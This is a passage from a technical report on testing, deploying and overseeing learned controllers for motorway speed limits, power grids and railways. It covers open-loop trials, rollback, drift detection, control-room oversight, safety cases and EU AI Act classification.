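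| Cruise control in 100 cars on Interstate 24 | Closed-loop, five days in November 2022 | Developers |
| Incident response plans on Interstate 24 | Advisory | Road operator |
| Low-voltage grid control in Friedrichshafen, Germany | Simulation with data from a real site | Grid operator, in the trade press |

Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed* describes a trial of cars whose controllers, trained by reinforcement learning, were meant to save fuel and smooth out stop-and-go traffic. The advisory system and the speed limits are part of the same software. Four control centre employees answered Castro and Barbour's survey, and their report concludes that staff usually received the recommendation they would have expected. Four answers are too few to estimate how often the recommendations are wrong.

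According to NS Energy, the German utility Stadtwerk am See worked with research institutes on prototype AI controllers for low-voltage grids. Its head of grid operation says they successfully simulated grid control using data from an industrial estate. This is a useful step, but the software did not control the estate's grid. Many German distribution companies also have few measurements of individual lines, and they cannot run even an open-loop trial without live measurements.

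Official headlines can also be misleading. The US Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit (VSL) System Using an AI-Based Algorithm on I-24* (2024) announced that the algorithm had reduced speed variations by 32.7 per cent. It appeared in April 2024, a month after the learned policy began controlling the signs, but the result came from a simulation of an earlier version with only three speeds. Delay rose by 5 per cent in the same simulation.

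### What an open-loop trial can and cannot test

An open-loop trial tests a new controller on real sensor data, including gaps and errors, without letting it affect the network. Engineers can measure how long the new controller takes to select an action, how often the guards change its actions, and where those actions differ from the current controller's. They should review each serious difference individually.

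The trial cannot show how the network would have responded to the agent's decisions. If a grid agent would have opened a breaker at 9:00 but the operator left it closed, the readings at 9:05 describe a grid on which the agent never acted. Its next decision therefore responds to a situation it might have prevented. Engineers can partly make up for this by running a simulation from the state recorded at 9:00 with the breaker open. The problem is smaller on a motorway where few drivers obey the signs, since traffic would have been similar whatever the signs showed.

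The number of decisions is a poor measure of how thorough the trial was. In 30 days, 67 signs produce about 5.8 million decisions, but at the rate Zhang and colleagues observed, there would be only about 95 cases of unexpected congestion. A trial in July would also include no ice. The operator should end the trial after an agreed number of peaks, incidents and equipment faults, rather than simply after a month.

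### Conditions for each stage

The Interstate 24 team had to start before the road was ready. Construction delays left the developers without field data, so they trained in simulation, and Castro and Barbour now recommend waiting until the devices work and engineers have validated the data. The conditions below combine the Interstate 24 stages with some that a riskier network would need:

| Stage | Conditions for starting | What the controller may do | Conditions for moving on |
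|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Validated data and a well-tuned conventional controller for comparison | Nothing outside the simulator | Passes tests on scenarios not used in training |
| Open-loop trial | Fixed version of the policy and guards; the live data it will use later | Record decisions | Enough peaks, incidents and faults; engineers have explained every serious disagreement |
| Acceptance test | Successful open-loop trial | Control a test copy of the operator's system | Correct response to lost data, late decisions and a switch to the old controller |
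| Limited closed-loop operation | Rehearsed rollback | Take a few reversible actions in one area at agreed hours | No violations caused by the controller; guards intervene about as often as expected |
| Full closed-loop operation | Successful limited operation in all important conditions | Perform the whole task within the guards | Continues only while monitoring results stay within set bounds |

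The Interstate 24 system skipped limited operation and took over all 67 signs on the same day. This was defensible because variable limits had already run on those signs for months and the guards keep every limit within a familiar range. A transmission grid offers less protection against a bad action. Its operator could first let the controller reverse its own earlier switching actions in one region, then allow a short list of approved new actions.

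Starting with only some of the agents causes a problem because the learned agents then have neighbours they did not train with. For example, learned control might end at sign 20, while the old rules control sign 21, the next one downstream. The agent at sign 20 was trained to receive a limit chosen by its own policy, and the mask needs the limit that sign 21 will actually show. A trial area should therefore be one continuous stretch, and engineers should simulate its borders with the old controller on the other side. For inverters, they also have to repeat the stability calculation for the mixture of old and new controllers.

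### Rolling back

Before live operation begins, the operator should write down what will trigger a rollback, since people under pressure to keep a project running may explain away bad results. Suitable triggers include a limit violation that the controller caused, several late decisions in a row, and a sudden increase in interventions by the guards.

The right fallback depends on the fault. If a new release behaves badly, restoring the previous one is usually enough. If the policy itself is the problem, the operator can go back to the conventional rules. But if the radar sensors are faulty, both the learned policy and the rules will receive false data, and only a fallback that needs no sensors, such as fixed limits, avoids the problem.

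A conventional controller needs up-to-date information when it takes over from a learned one. Running it open-loop beside the learned controller, as on Interstate 24 in June 2024, keeps its inputs current and lets staff compare the two controllers' choices at any time. The handover also needs testing. If a learned grid controller has split three substations, the old procedures may not work in that configuration, and returning to the normal configuration takes several switching actions that each need a check.

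### Drift and retraining

A fixed policy can perform worse over time because the network around it changes. Traffic grows, sensors lose accuracy and drivers get used to the signs. Engineers call such gradual changes drift.

One way to detect drift is to compare the distribution of recent inputs with an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues' 2024 paper uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one sample would have to move to match the other. For a single quantity and two samples of equal size, sort both and average the differences:

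$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left| x_{(k)} - y_{(k)} \right|.$$

If the reference speeds are 20, 30, 50, 60 and 70 mph and the new ones are 25, 30, 40, 65 and 70, the distance is (5 + 0 + 10 + 5 + 0)/5 = 4 mph.

Zhang and colleagues compared ten simulated samples with peak-hour samples from ten real days. The simulated samples differed little from each other, the real days differed more, and the differences between simulated and real samples were the largest. An alarm that compared live traffic with the training simulation would therefore sound from the first day. Engineers should instead use days of live operation on which the controller worked well as the reference, and set the threshold above the normal differences between those days. They should also keep the original reference, because a slow change may never trigger the alarm if they replace the reference every month.

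How often the guards intervene is a simpler signal. In the eastbound peak, speed matching changed 11.7 per cent of decisions on an average day, with a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. A day above about 23 per cent would be more than three standard deviations above the mean and worth investigating. Neither signal measures the outcome, so the operator also needs to keep counting missed warnings with independent sensors.

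Castro and Barbour write that the Interstate 24 software "is now learning from real-world scenarios", but Zhang and colleagues describe a policy that learned in simulation and was deployed on the road in tested releases. If the policy kept changing during operation, the month-long trial would have tested a different policy from the one in control. An operator should train a new version separately and keep the live one fixed until the new version has passed its tests.

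How many tests to repeat depends on the change:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Guard threshold or maximum speed | Replay of recorded days, final-output check, acceptance test |
| New sensors or a different averaging period | Open-loop trial, acceptance test, new drift reference |
| Retrained policy | Every stage, starting with new simulated scenarios |
| New lanes, lines or tracks | Updated simulator, then every stage |

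All 67 signs share one policy, so deploying a retrained version changes every sign at once, and any new fault can appear along the whole road. Engineers can limit this risk by running the new version on one stretch first. Frequent releases also make long-term results harder to interpret. The team had completed 16 software releases by December 2024, some of which changed the speed-limit controller, so the crash figures for that year cover more than one version.

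NewsChannel 5's *Pay to skip traffic* reports that a private consortium will add two toll lanes in each direction along 26 miles of Interstate 24, with construction expected to begin in 2027. The policy trained on a road with four lanes in its direction, and the control system posts one speed limit for all of them. If traffic moves at 65 mph in the toll lanes and 20 mph in the others, an average speed would describe neither, so before retraining the agents, the operator would have to decide which lanes they observe.

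## Organising human oversight in the control room

The 67 speed-limit agents on Interstate 24 each make a decision every 30 seconds, for a total of 134 decisions a minute. If a person needed ten seconds to check each one, every minute of operation would take 22 minutes to check. Checking only the decisions that the guards change would reduce the work, but not enough for one person to keep up. In the eastbound peak, the guards changed about one decision in seven at signs with the normal maximum, and at that rate 67 signs would produce 19 cases a minute.

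Suppose $n$ agents each propose an action every $T$ seconds and a person needs $c$ seconds to check one. The checks then take up a share

$$\rho = \frac{n\,c}{T}$$

of that person's time. On Interstate 24 the share is 67 × 10 / 30, or about 22, and one person cannot keep up with anything above 1.

An operator whose average workload is low can still fall behind, because proposals come in clusters. If a grid controller makes six proposals an hour and the operator needs two minutes to check each one, checking takes 20 per cent of the operator's time. But if a storm produces five proposals at once, the operator approves the last one after ten minutes. In the earlier example of an overloaded line, that is a minute too late for a switching action.

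### Approving, supervising or setting limits

A person who cannot approve every action can still supervise by letting the agents act and intervening when something looks wrong. This works only if the person can notice the problem, understand it and act in time to prevent harm. For example, if a bad order of trains will cause a deadlock in ten minutes, a dispatcher who needs two minutes to notice, three to find a remedy and one to carry it out has four minutes to spare.

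The voltage error in the two inverters with one step of delay grows too quickly for a person to intervene. Their oscillation grew by about 35 per cent per step, so an error of 0.5 per cent exceeds 5 per cent after eight steps, or 0.8 seconds at one step every 100 milliseconds. People can only set the limits on such controllers in advance and review the records afterwards.

| Decision | Suitable oversight | What people do |
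|---|---|---|
| Inverter response, within a second | Limits and later review | Engineers set gains and ranges, then check the records |
| Signal phases, every few seconds | Limits and later review | Engineers set minimum and maximum greens; staff can return to the timetable |
| Motorway speed limits, every 30 seconds | Supervision | Staff watch for odd patterns and can lower a maximum or restore the old rules |
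| Remedy for an overloaded line, within minutes | Approval, if few proposals arrive together | Operators compare simulated remedies |
| Train order, within minutes | Approval or supervision | Dispatchers check the trains that matter most |
| Switching plan for the next day | Approval | Operators choose among several plans |

The Swiss transmission operator Swissgrid (2026) has an AI tool in live use that calculates how much control energy (reserve power that corrects imbalances between generation and demand) the grid needs, picks the cheapest offers and activates them without human approval. Operators regularly check and categorise the results afterwards. Such a review can stop a fault from recurring but cannot undo the harm already done, so the limits on such a tool have to be tight enough for the network to withstand a fault that lasts until the next review.

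### AI4REALNET's three levels

The AI4REALNET project divides control between people and AI into three levels. Politecnico di Milano, a project partner, lists them as full human control with AI assistance, co-learning between AI and people, and "trustworthy (human certified) full AI-based control". *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, describes how people and AI share the work at each level.

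Under full human control, the AI may collect and combine information and suggest actions, but the operator carries out every action. The operator therefore still needs all the skills of manual control, plus the ability to judge the AI's suggestions.

At the middle level, the operator and the AI both observe, decide and act, and each can learn from the other's behaviour. They have to keep each other informed about who is doing what. If an operator opens a breaker while an agent is preparing to open another, the two actions may be unsafe together even if each is safe alone, just as with two agents at neighbouring substations.

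Under full AI control, the operator directs autonomous functions that each do one simple, understandable task, and ideally never has to intervene inside them. When something fails, the system must be able to return to lower levels of automation, where a person can control individual elements. Operators therefore have less to do than at any other level in normal conditions, but face the hardest work during a failure. The term "certified" also needs defining, including who certifies the controller, for which conditions, and whether a retrained version needs a new certificate.

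A control room can use different levels of automation for different tasks. Mussi and colleagues describe highly automated train rescheduling in which supervisors adjust the system's priorities and delay thresholds rather than approve individual decisions. For airspace, they describe "management by consent", a step below full automation, in which the AI acts only with a person's approval.

The time left before a problem matters too. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, held two sessions in the control room of TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, and asked operators to think aloud as they worked. As an expected overload comes closer, the forecast gets more reliable but the operator has less time. The researchers designed a different way of working for each stage:

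- In real time, after an unplanned outage, the operator narrows the search to one region and a few minutes of computing, and the AI returns remedies. The operator picks one.
- Several hours ahead, the operator fixes the setting of one substation, asks for plans for the rest, and repeats this until a set of plans covers the likely forecasts. The system then keeps recalculating and alerts the operator if a plan stops working.
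- A day ahead, weather forecasts may disagree about where the overload will be. The operator asks for plans for two of them, has the AI test each plan against the other forecast, and may then wait before acting.

In all three designs, the operator mainly helps by restricting the search, which uses local knowledge and saves computing time. This could also exclude the best remedy, such as a switching action just outside the region the operator chose, so the system should at least report when a quick wider search finds a better action. The designs are based on only two sessions, and a trial is needed to show whether operators decide better with them.

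### What the operator needs to see

AI4REALNET is developing an interface called InteractiveAI for power grids, railways and air traffic. Its four panels show the current state of the network, a timeline of events, alerts and recommended actions. In Mussi and colleagues' power grid example, one alert reports that line 7 is "overloaded by 112%", and another warns of a risk on a different line after a single failure. The interface recommends changing the configuration of substation 5 or reducing generator 2 by 3 megawatts, and shows indicators of each action's effect.

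The "overload of 112 per cent" in the first alert presumably means a loading of 1.12, which leaves the operator about ten minutes. Taken literally, it means a loading of 2.12, at which Grid2Op would disconnect the line at once. An alert should therefore give the loading, the limit and the time left.

The operator also has to compare the recommended actions with each other and with doing nothing. Suppose the interface showed these figures, which are invented:

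| Option | Line 7 afterwards | Worst loading after any single failure | Time needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.12 | 1.45 | – | – |
| Change substation 5 | 0.91 | 1.22 | 1 minute | None |
| Reduce generator 2 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 7 minutes | €400 |

The third column shows the operator that only the generator change also protects the grid against the next failure, and that three minutes remain to choose it. Without that column, the switching action would look better in every respect.

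A confidence figure needs a label showing what it measures. If a policy network gives an action a probability of 90 per cent, that is the strength of its preference for the action, not the chance that the action will work. A range is more useful, such as a predicted loading of 0.91 that should stay below 0.97 nine times out of ten. The reason given for an alarm should make clear whether the grid is in danger or the controller is receiving unfamiliar data, since the two call for different responses. Even well-explained alarms lose their value if most of them are false.

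Bessa lists uncertainty estimates and a dashboard of explanations among the functions that feed this interface. In early 2026, the project planned to integrate the components in April on a virtual machine at RTE, the French grid operator. CORDIS reports that the project has protocols for measuring workload and trust through InteractiveAI, but gives no results from operators.

Mussi and colleagues also propose that future assistants estimate an operator's stress from physiological data and adjust how much information they display, without the operator consciously noticing. This could prevent overload, but operators cannot ask for information they don't know is hidden, and that information may be important. A visible switch between a short and a full display would avoid this problem.

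### GridOptions at TenneT

GridOptions is one of the first AI-based decision aids that a transmission operator has put into a control room. It recommends next-day switching plans for part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid, where many new solar parks have changed the power flows and TenneT can reconfigure nine substations. The first version uses search and optimisation rather than reinforcement learning, but the control-room operator's task would be much the same if a learned policy proposed the plans.

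Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, explain how the program builds its plans:

1. It calculates approximate flows for every permitted configuration at every time step, both with all elements in service and after single failures. At most three busbar couplers (the switches that join a substation's two busbars) may be open across the area.
2. It keeps configurations that stay within limits for as much of the day as possible.
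3. It gives each change of configuration and each high loading a cost, and finds the cheapest sequence for the day. It repeats this with many different weightings of the costs.
4. It groups similar plans, keeps 20 to 30 varied ones, and checks them with the power-flow software that the control room already uses.

The operator sees a table that lists, for each plan and hour, the highest loading with and without a failure, the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark high loadings. The operator can also open the results for each possible failure and a drawing of each substation's new settings. On one example day, the default plan with all couplers closed would have exceeded the limits for many hours if an element had failed, while an alternative removed all but one of these overloads. Simple plans often lower the loading of congested lines by 10 to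 20 per cent, according to TenneT's first account of the tool.

Operators could not keep up with new plans every day, because they have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they use it. If that takes five minutes per plan, 25 plans take about two hours. Calculating the plans was also too slow. TenneT therefore runs the full search offline and gives the operators a fixed shortlist, which it updates about once a month after discussing new plans with them. The shortlist may lack the best plan for an unusual day, but operators know every plan on it.

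Faster computers do not remove this limit on human attention. The prototype in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) recommended switching actions in less than a second, checked them against single failures and left the choice to the operator. At that speed, almost all the delay comes from the operator's own check.

Operators also have knowledge that is not built into a program, so developers should find out why they reject a plan before calling the rejection a mistake. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed proposed topologies to operators, asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why, and turned the answers into constraints for the optimiser. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential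 Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, build operators' preferences into the planner's objectives. Besides the worst loading after a failure, the planner minimises the number of switching actions and of departures from the normal topology, and the time spent away from it.

Such tools are still rare in live use. A review by NESO, Great Britain's electricity system operator, found that topology optimisation was still used only in test environments or for limited support in control rooms.

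### What the trial with operators measured

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four made no mistakes and needed no help, two had a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. All scores run from 0 to 100:

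| Measure | Score | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI tools | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |

The trial is good evidence that these operators can use the tool because, although only eight people took part, they were the whole user group. The workload and usability scores are much weaker evidence because they come from three people, two of whom the researchers chose for their excellent results in the first part. A workload score of zero is also a poor baseline, since no later version can improve on it.

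More importantly for safety, the tool never gave poor advice during the trial, and the operators were not under heavy load. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest testing both conditions. The trial also had no comparison with operators working without the tool. It therefore measured neither over-reliance nor unjustified rejection, and it could not show whether GridOptions improves decisions.

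Operators sometimes skipped the last step, which was to open the drawing and check the exact switching actions, because they already knew them. This saves time and is reasonable when the shortlist is fixed. But if an update changed the switching actions in a familiar plan, operators who skipped the check would approve the change without seeing it.

A trial of over-reliance has to include bad advice on purpose. Suppose an operator judges 40 simulated recommendations, 30 good and 10 bad, and accepts 27 of the good ones and six of the bad. The operator has decided correctly in 31 cases out of 40, or 78 per cent, but accepting every recommendation would have scored 75 per cent. The two error rates are more informative, because they show that the operator accepted 60 per cent of the bad recommendations and rejected 10 per cent of the good ones.

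In part of the trial, bad advice must also be as rare as it is in service. People who expect a planted error in every fourth case will look for it. If one recommendation in 50 is bad and an operator receives five per shift, the operator sees a bad one every ten shifts on average and has good reason to relax in between.

Mussi and colleagues state that people who only supervise soon become less vigilant and more tired, and that they lose skills they do not use. They also warn that present decision aids often add monotonous monitoring. They cite human-factors research but give no sample sizes or effect sizes. Much of that research comes from aviation and laboratory tasks, often with students, so it is better evidence that these effects exist than of how large they would be among grid operators or train dispatchers.

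One proposed remedy is to make the operator a "director", who sets goals for the agents and lets them divide the work. For example, the operator might ask for 20 per cent less load in one region, and the system would show which generators and switching actions it plans to use. This keeps the operator involved in choosing goals, but it gives no practice in switching a substation by hand, which is the skill the operator will need if the agents fail.

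### Do explanations improve decisions?

Mussi and colleagues support explaining recommendations to operators, but concede that there is little empirical evidence on how greater transparency affects response time, workload or situational awareness. Developers nonetheless often assume that an operator who understands a recommendation will judge it better.

An explanation can help an operator reject bad advice only if it looks different when the advice is bad. "Switch substation 5 because this relieves line 7" is true whether or not the action overloads another line. It may do harm by giving a bad action a convincing reason. A list of the highest line loadings after every possible failure would reveal the overload, although it would not show how the agent chose the action. If the data show an open breaker as closed, both the explanation and the list will be wrong, and only a comparison with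 measured flows will reveal the error.

GridOptions gives operators evidence for and against several plans instead of a single recommendation. Its developers say this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. The argument is sensible, because operators who have to choose among plans cannot simply press "accept", but they could still pick the top row of the table every time. Researchers could test the claim by giving three groups of operators the same cases, including some in which the system proposes a bad action. One group would see a bare recommendation, another a recommendation with an explanation, and the third several plans side by side. The researchers would compare the share of bad actions each group accepts and the time each group takes. Asking operators whether they found the explanation helpful would not test the claim.

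Dividing control among many agents makes each decision simpler and therefore easier to understand, as Mussi and colleagues argue, but it makes the combined effect harder to explain. In the earlier example of two inverters, each follows a one-line rule and the explanation of each correction would be clear, yet the voltages oscillate. The operator of such a system needs a view of the combined effect as well as 67 or 200 separate reasons.

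### Taking over from many agents at once

Leyli-abadi and colleagues require that a system under full AI control be able to fall back to human intervention, but they leave the procedure to each operator. The person on shift should be able to switch the agents off without asking anyone, because a call to a manager may take longer than the problem allows. Switching them on again is less urgent, so it can require a second person and an engineer who has found the cause. Where an agent's area crosses the border between two control rooms, the rules should name one lead operator in advance.

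"Off" also needs a definition, because the agents leave the network in whatever state they have created. In the earlier inverter example, the inverter was absorbing reactive power of 0.6 to hold the voltage at 1.05. If switching off the agent set this to zero, the voltage would jump to 1.074, above the limit. A suitable definition depends on the network:

| Network | What the agents leave behind | What "off" should do |
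|---|---|---|
| Inverters | Reactive power at each connection | Hold the present value, then move gradually to the droop curve |
| Speed-limit signs | A sequence of limits approaching a queue | Let the old rules continue from the limits now on display |
| Transmission grid | Split substations | Stop new actions but keep the topology until the operator has checked each step back |
| Railway | Trains on their way to shared track | Let each train reach a place where it blocks no other, then hold it there |

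The operator then has to understand the state of the network. Looking through 36 substations at 30 seconds each takes 18 minutes. If the screen lists only the five that differ from the normal topology, it takes two and a half minutes. This is a good reason to limit departures from the normal topology, as GridOptions does with its maximum of three open couplers. The limit reduces capacity somewhat every day, but it lets the operator take over faster on the rare day that is needed.

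One operator cannot do the work of 67 agents, so a conventional controller has to take over from all of them first. The operator can then take manual control of the few places that need it. If only one region is in trouble, the operator may prefer to switch off only that region's agents. As with a trial area, engineers have to test that mixture of controllers beforehand. If all the agents share one policy and the fault is in that policy, a partial switch-off leaves the fault active elsewhere.

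Operators have to take over from the agents too rarely for real takeovers to serve as practice. If one happens every two years and the control room has five shift teams, each team faces one every ten years on average. Teams therefore have to rehearse in a simulator, starting from difficult states that the agents have actually produced and without knowing when the agents will fail. Running the real network by hand on a quiet day each month would keep routine skills fresh but would not prepare operators for a storm.

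An operator could choose the interval between rehearsals by testing some teams one month after their last rehearsal and others after three or six months, and recording the time from the alarm to the first correct action. The interval should depend on the slowest team's time, because an average would hide a team that responds too late. If a line can bear its overload for 10 minutes and the slowest team needs 8 minutes after three months but 12 after six, three months is the longest acceptable interval of those tested.

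### When only seconds remain

Researchers disagree about whether a person in the loop adds safety in fast events. Data centres can change their demand within tens of milliseconds, according to a statement from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, carried by AZoM. Todd Hay, a researcher at the laboratory, argues that people cannot operate at that speed, so the grid needs automated tools, including AI. Mussi and colleagues say that a human in the loop is essential for preventing critical failures and that final decisions should be under human supervision, but they acknowledge that it is an open question how far such oversight is feasible.

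Hay is clearly right about the speed. But he also wants the tools to help a person make "an informed decision", and no display can make that possible within tens of milliseconds. At that speed the action has to be fully automatic, and a well-tested fixed rule may do it better than a learned agent. The case for people in the loop is strongest for failures that the designers did not foresee, since a person with enough time may notice that a recommendation makes no sense even though it passes every automatic check.

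The Iberian blackout gives both sides some support. The last 38 seconds were too short for manual control, but automatic relays made the voltage rise further. People had time to act only before the collapse began, and even then their response to the oscillations raised the voltage.

Whether an approval step adds safety depends on how many bad actions the person catches and how much harm the delay does. Let $p$ be the share of proposed actions that are bad, $q$ the share of those that the person catches, $L$ the loss from a bad action, and $D$ the average loss from delaying a good one. Approval is worthwhile if

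$$p\,q\,L > (1-p)\,D.$$

Suppose a person must approve each action, 1 per cent of actions are bad, and a bad action costs €1 million. With ten minutes available, the person catches 80 per cent of the bad actions and the delay does no harm, so approval saves €8,000 per action on average. With ten seconds available, the person catches perhaps 20 per cent, which saves €2,000. If the delay also makes one good action in 100 come too late, at a cost of €1 million each time, the delay costs an average of €9,900 per action. Approval then loses €7,900 per action overall and makes the grid less safe.

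## Deciding whether the evidence is sufficient

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a distribution company wants learned agents to control the voltage on a feeder with ten solar inverters, which currently follow droop curves. As in the earlier example, each inverter has an effect of 0.3 on its own voltage and 0.1 on every other inverter's, so the largest eigenvalue of $X$ is 1.2. The agents act every 100 milliseconds.

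### A safety case for one feeder

The top claim has to be specific enough to fail. Here it might be that, with these ten inverters and the feeder in its normal configuration, the agents keep the voltage within 5 per cent of its reference at least as reliably as the droop curves do, and that any fault returns the inverters to those curves within ten seconds. Five claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption | Approval ends if |
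|---|---|---|---|
| Each action keeps the predicted voltage within limits | Projection with a margin; tests of the final output | Model errors stay within the margin | Predicted and measured voltages differ by more than the margin |
| The agents are stable together | Verified slope bound of 0.4; stability calculation | Known reactances, ten inverters, at most two steps of delay | Any of the three changes |
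| The agents do no worse than the droop curves | Simulation, open-loop trial, live comparison | Future weather and demand resemble the test period | Voltage leaves the limits more often than the droop curves' record allows |
| Faults hand control to the droop curves | Hardware tests with lost data, stuck readings and late decisions | Installed devices match the tested ones | A handover fails or takes more than ten seconds |
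| The company learns of every change | Register of inverters and software versions | Owners and manufacturers report changes | An inverter runs unknown software |

The second claim rests on a calculation. With $d$ steps of delay, small voltage errors die out if

$$k\lambda_{\max} < 2\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2(2d+1)}\right).$$

The right-hand side is 0.62 with two steps of delay and 0.45 with three. The steepest permitted policy has a slope of 0.4, and 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48, so the agents are stable with two steps of delay.

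To test the third claim, the engineers could choose each day at random between the agents and the droop curves. Suppose that after 60 days of each, the voltage has left the limits on 12 droop days and five agent days. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large in the agents' favour would arise about 6 per cent of the time. This is decent evidence that the agents are no worse on ordinary days, but it is almost no help in judging how they handle rare faults, for which the company has to rely on the other claims.

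### How one extra step of delay undoes the case

Suppose the inverter manufacturer sends out a software update that averages each voltage reading over a longer period to reduce noise. This increases the delay from two steps to three. The product is still 0.48, but the limit is now 0.45, so the voltages begin to oscillate. The oscillation grows by about 1.6 per cent per step, and an error of 0.1 per cent exceeds 5 per cent after about 25 seconds.

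The update weakens more than the stability claim. The projection now works from older readings, so its margin may be too small. The simulations, live comparison and hardware tests all used the old two-step delay, so simulating more years would not have helped. All this evidence depended on the fifth claim, which had seemed merely administrative. If the company is 99 per cent sure of everything else but only 80 per cent sure that it will hear of such updates, it cannot be more than 80 per cent sure of an argument that needs both.

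The company could lower the slope bound to 0.35, which is stable with a three-step delay but leaves a margin of only 6 per cent. It would be better for each inverter to change its reactive power slightly at start-up, measure how long the voltage reading takes to respond, and stay on its droop curve if that is more than two steps. The droop curve is a suitable fallback because it sets reactive power directly from the voltage instead of adding a correction at every step. In the linear model, it is stable with any delay if its slope is below 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

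### When EU law treats a controller as high-risk

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in electricity supply and road traffic. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure endangers them. Software used solely for purposes such as efficiency or convenience does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

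The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this narrowly. A system counts only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and the company using it has been designated as critical by a member state. Assessors should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls this a "narrow gateway" in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

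The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples:

| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes |
| Analyses traffic flow without changing signals | No |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |
| Warns a control room of an impending outage | No |
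| Forecasts electricity demand | No |

The third and fourth examples are hard to tell apart. The Commission's reasoning for the fifth, that a wrong warning does not create an outage, is too simple because operators act on warnings. In Spain, their response to the oscillations raised the voltage. None of the electricity examples is a learned controller that acts on the grid by itself.

The feeder agents are probably a safety component, because they exist to keep voltage within limits and overvoltage damages appliances. Independent overvoltage relays in the inverters would weaken that conclusion. If the company isn't designated as critical, the agents fall outside the category on the Commission's reading, however they behave. The developer may not know whether the company is designated, because designations can be confidential. The Commission suggests that a designated company require compliance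 in the purchase contract. A European copy of the Interstate 24 system would probably be high-risk if a designated road authority ran it, since changing speed limits in response to traffic resembles the traffic-light example.

These readings may change. The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) in May, before the amendment, and the draft's list of protective functions leaves little room for a controller that qualifies only because its failure is dangerous. The draft also states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

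### What the high-risk duties require

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to identify foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Tests must use measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance to suit the system's purpose. The Act doesn't set these thresholds, so someone still has to decide, for example, how many days of overvoltage a year are acceptable.

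Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must cope as far as possible with faults and inconsistencies, including those from interaction with other systems. On the feeder, such interaction includes inverters reacting to each other. Backup plans are one permitted way to meet this requirement. The provider must also guard against manipulated training data and inputs.

Article 14 of the Act requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, resist trusting it automatically, override it, and stop it in a safe state. Because the measures have to fit the risk and the degree of autonomy, nobody has to approve ten voltage corrections a second. The Act still requires a safe definition of "off", which for the inverters means a gradual return to the droop curves.

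Providers of systems for electricity and road traffic assess their own compliance, without an outside body. A declaration of conformity is therefore the provider's own claim, and a careful buyer will ask for the evidence behind it.

These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to controllers in electricity supply and road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already in service on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the distribution company is private and switches on its agents in November 2027, they could be exempt for years. The amendment does not settle whether retraining is a significant design change. Retraining can alter every action the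 agents take, so the company should assume that it counts as one.

### Why railways and aviation follow another route

The Act's infrastructure category covers road traffic but not railways or aviation. AI in those two sectors can become high-risk as part of a regulated product. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, the AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must require third-party assessment. Even then, most of the Act does not apply directly, because the European Union leaves the detailed requirements for railways and aviation to sector legislation. Future aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's requirements "into account", which gives rule-makers some freedom. So Article 14 does not automatically bind a train controller in August 2028.

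Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013 sets a binding method for judging significant changes to railways. A railway can show that it controls a hazard by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing the system with a similar accepted one, or by estimating the risk explicitly. A new learned controller usually has neither an established code nor a similar predecessor, so its risk has to be estimated explicitly. For a technical failure that could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, the strictest target is about one failure per billion operating hours. By the 3/n bound, demonstrating this through testing alone would take three billion hours without failure, or about 342,000 years.

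Railway and aviation standards therefore depend heavily on how engineers build the software. EN 50129 requires a safety case for signalling equipment, and EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, covers the software. The 2011 edition of EN 50128 did not recommend artificial intelligence for fault correction at any of its four safety integrity levels. In aviation, DO-178C covers software on aircraft and DO-278A covers ground systems such as air traffic control. Engineers write requirements, trace the code back to them, and at the more demanding levels show that tests have exercised every branch.

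Branch coverage means little for a neural network. Take a small voltage policy that must never output more than 1.5 for inputs between 0 and 2:

$$y = \max(0, x) - 5\max(0, x-1.8).$$

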